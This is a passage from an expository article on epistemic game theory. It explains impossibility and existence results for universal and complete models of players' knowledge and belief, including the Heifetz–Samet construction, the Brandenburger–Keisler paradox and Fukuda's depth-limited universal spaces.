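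Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank*, prove that this kind of gap can recur without end. One can sort a model's states by the basic facts, then by what players know about those facts, then by what they know about that knowledge, and so on, continuing past the first infinite sequence of stages. The model's rank is the stage after which sorting separates no more states. A map that preserves knowledge can't take a model into one of lower rank. Heifetz and Samet construct models of every rank with only two players and one coin toss, so no model can contain them all.

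In their story, each player is either sober or drunk at each stage:

- A player who is sober at stage 0 knows how the coin landed.
- A player who is sober at any later stage that has a stage just before it knows whether the other player was sober at that preceding stage.
- Before each stage that follows an infinite sequence, both players give in to drink at some point and stay drunk until that stage. A player who is then sober knows whether the other's last unbroken stretch of drunkenness began at an even or an odd stage.

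A player can't tell from what she learned earlier in the sequence whether that stage was even or odd. She was drunk from some point on, so she can't rule out that the other player stayed sober longer. Whether she knows this is then a new fact that the other player may or may not know.

### More sets than states

Complete models have a simpler problem with the number of states they need. Suppose Ann and Bob each have their own states, and each player's possibility sets consist of the other's states. If Bob has three states, they form seven non-empty sets, so Ann needs at least seven states for each of those sets to be her possibility set at some state. But seven states form 127 non-empty sets, so Bob needs at least 127 states, and so on.

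If players can have any non-empty possibility set, no model is complete except the trivial one where each player has a single state. This is true even of infinite models, because Georg Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members. Brandenburger published this argument in 2003.

Probabilities avoid the problem because they apply only to certain sets. The probabilities of the open intervals with rational endpoints determine a probability distribution over the points between 0 and 1. There are only countably many such intervals, so there are no more distributions than points. There are also no more closed sets (sets that contain all their limit points) than points, because a closed set is determined by which of these intervals contain none of its points. The counting argument therefore applies to models that allow every possibility set, but not to all models of qualitative belief.

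### The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox

*An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (Brandenburger and Keisler, 2006) shows that a model must lack some beliefs even if players need only those they can put into words. This holds even for an infinite model, which has enough states for every sentence in a language with countably many symbols, since such a language has only countably many sentences.

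They say that a player assumes an event if her possibility set is exactly that event, so that it is her strongest belief. This isn't the lexicographic attitude of the same name that theorists use to derive iterated admissibility. Brandenburger and Keisler then consider this configuration of beliefs:

Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Suppose Ann believes Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe his assumption is wrong, then what she thinks he assumes is true, so she must also believe his assumption is right. If she doesn't believe his assumption is wrong, then what she thinks he assumes is false, so she must believe his assumption is wrong.

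Let D be the set of Ann's states x such that Bob has ruled out x in every state of his that she considers possible at x. Suppose that at some state x, Ann believes that Bob assumes D.

1. If x is in D, take any state of Bob's that she considers possible. Bob has ruled out x there. But he assumes D, so he considers every state in D possible, including x. This is a contradiction.
2. If x is not in D, she considers possible some state where Bob considers x possible. He assumes D there, so he considers only states in D possible. So x is in D, which is again a contradiction.

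The argument needs Bob to assume D and not just believe it. If he only believed D, he could leave x out of his possibility set, and there would be no contradiction in the first case.

So Ann can't believe that Bob assumes D. If D is true at some state, then either Bob never assumes it, or he assumes it at some state and Ann can't believe that he does. If D isn't true at any state, Brandenburger and Keisler show that one of a few simpler beliefs is missing, such as Ann's belief that Bob rules out nothing.

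Brandenburger and Keisler proved that no model is complete for its own first-order language. This language can describe who considers which states possible and combine these descriptions using "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". They interpret the theorem to mean that if players can use the same tools as the theorist, there are statements the players can think about but can't assume. Karimi has since given a version of the paradox that avoids self-reference.

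### Languages that escape the theorem

If the language doesn't mention the players' beliefs, complete models are easy to construct. Complete models also exist if only Ann must be able to assume every set of Bob's states, since we can give her one type for each set. But this doesn't guarantee that Bob has all the beliefs he might need about Ann.

We could instead require only that players be able to believe every possible statement, not assume it. Brandenburger and Keisler construct such a model by making each type certain of a single state of the other player, with a different type for each state. Every non-empty set then contains a state that some type is sure of, so that type believes the set. But nobody in this model is unsure about the other player. In Game 1, for example, the weak rule allows Row to play B only if she considers both columns possible, so B would be irrational at every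 state.

Another option is to remove "not" from the language, while keeping "and", "or", "every", "some", belief and assumption. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that complete models then exist for any finite or countable strategy sets. Players can no longer express D, but they can express its opposite, that Ann considers possible a state in which Bob considers her own state possible.

In a finite game, this language can still express the weak rule. Ann's choice is rational if, for each alternative, she considers possible some state where her choice does at least as well. We can write this without "not" by listing, for each alternative, the strategies of Bob's against which her choice does at least as well. The language can therefore also express belief in rationality, belief in that belief, and so on to any finite level. Brandenburger and Keisler leave open whether some language has complete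 models for every game and can also express everything needed to derive procedures such as iterated admissibility.

Their models allow only closed possibility sets, and every non-empty closed set is the possibility set of some type. This excludes some beliefs that seem reasonable. For example, if an endless exchange of messages is the limit of longer and longer finite exchanges, Ann can't consider every finite number of messages possible while being sure that the exchange will stop. According to Brandenburger and Keisler, the complete models behind the theorems on strong belief and iterated admissibility also rely on topological assumptions that restrict what players can express.

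### Limiting the depth of reasoning

We can get a universal model without restricting possibility sets to closed ones by limiting how many beliefs players may combine. For a fixed infinite size κ, we require the conjunction of fewer than κ events to be an event, but we don't require this of larger conjunctions. Meier uses this condition for finitely additive probabilities. For each suitable κ, a universal model exists, and its states are the descriptions that players can give using conjunctions of fewer than κ statements.

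In *The existence of universal qualitative belief spaces*, Fukuda (2024) obtains universal models for qualitative belief and for knowledge by specifying how deeply players can reason about each other's beliefs. This depth may go beyond every finite level. In *The Hierarchical construction of a universal qualitative belief space*, Fukuda (2025) builds such a model from belief hierarchies and shows that it contains all the coherent ones. With probabilistic beliefs, a model built this way can fail to contain every coherent hierarchy unless we make topological assumptions.

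The drawback is that the model treats two situations as the same if they differ only beyond the chosen depth. This doesn't matter for common belief in rationality in a finite game, because iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies ends after finitely many rounds. But there is no general limit to how many rounds infinite games may need, so no single depth is enough for all of them. Still, Fukuda proves that for any strategic-form game with ordinal payoffs, there is a universal model in which common belief in rationality implies iterated deletion.

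A model can also be universal, meaning that every other model fits inside it, without being complete. Meier constructed a universal model in 2008 for players who have both knowledge and probabilities. In *On the completeness of the universal knowledge–belief space*, Pintér (2011) shows that there are probability distributions over this model's states that no player in it has, so the model doesn't contain every belief a player could have about it.

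### Is qualitative belief the obstacle?

Numerical beliefs alone are not enough to avoid the problem. The best evidence is Meier's proof that no universal model exists for finitely additive probabilities either, if every set of states counts as an event. The proof adapts Heifetz and Samet's story about sober and drunk players.

| Beliefs | Restriction | Does a universal model exist? |
|---|---|---|
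| Countably additive probabilities | Only measurable sets are events | Yes |
| Finitely additive probabilities | Only conjunctions of fewer than κ events must be events | Yes |
| Finitely additive probabilities | None, so every set is an event | No |
| Qualitative belief or knowledge | Players reason up to a fixed depth | Yes |
| Knowledge | None, so every set is an event | No |

With either knowledge or finitely additive probabilities, a player's beliefs about every finite number of messages need not determine whether she thinks the exchange will ever stop. Countable additivity removes this weakness. Heifetz and Samet note that their proof for type spaces needs only the continuity that countable additivity provides and the requirement that an event's value be at least as high as that of any event that implies it. The proof therefore also covers some numerical measures of belief that aren't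 probabilities. Closed possibility sets have a similar kind of continuity, and Mariotti, Meier and Piccione constructed a universal model for them in 2005.

Probabilistic beliefs can also lack a universal model for other reasons. *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* shows that if players may reason to only a finite depth, no type space contains all the others, even though every individual belief hierarchy can be represented by a type.

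The impossibility result for knowledge therefore depends on letting players reason about every set of states. But even after we restrict the events, qualitative and probabilistic belief still differ. With countably additive probabilities, the finite layers of belief determine all the later ones. With unrestricted possibility sets, each further infinite stage can add something new, so the theorist has to decide where the players' reasoning stops.
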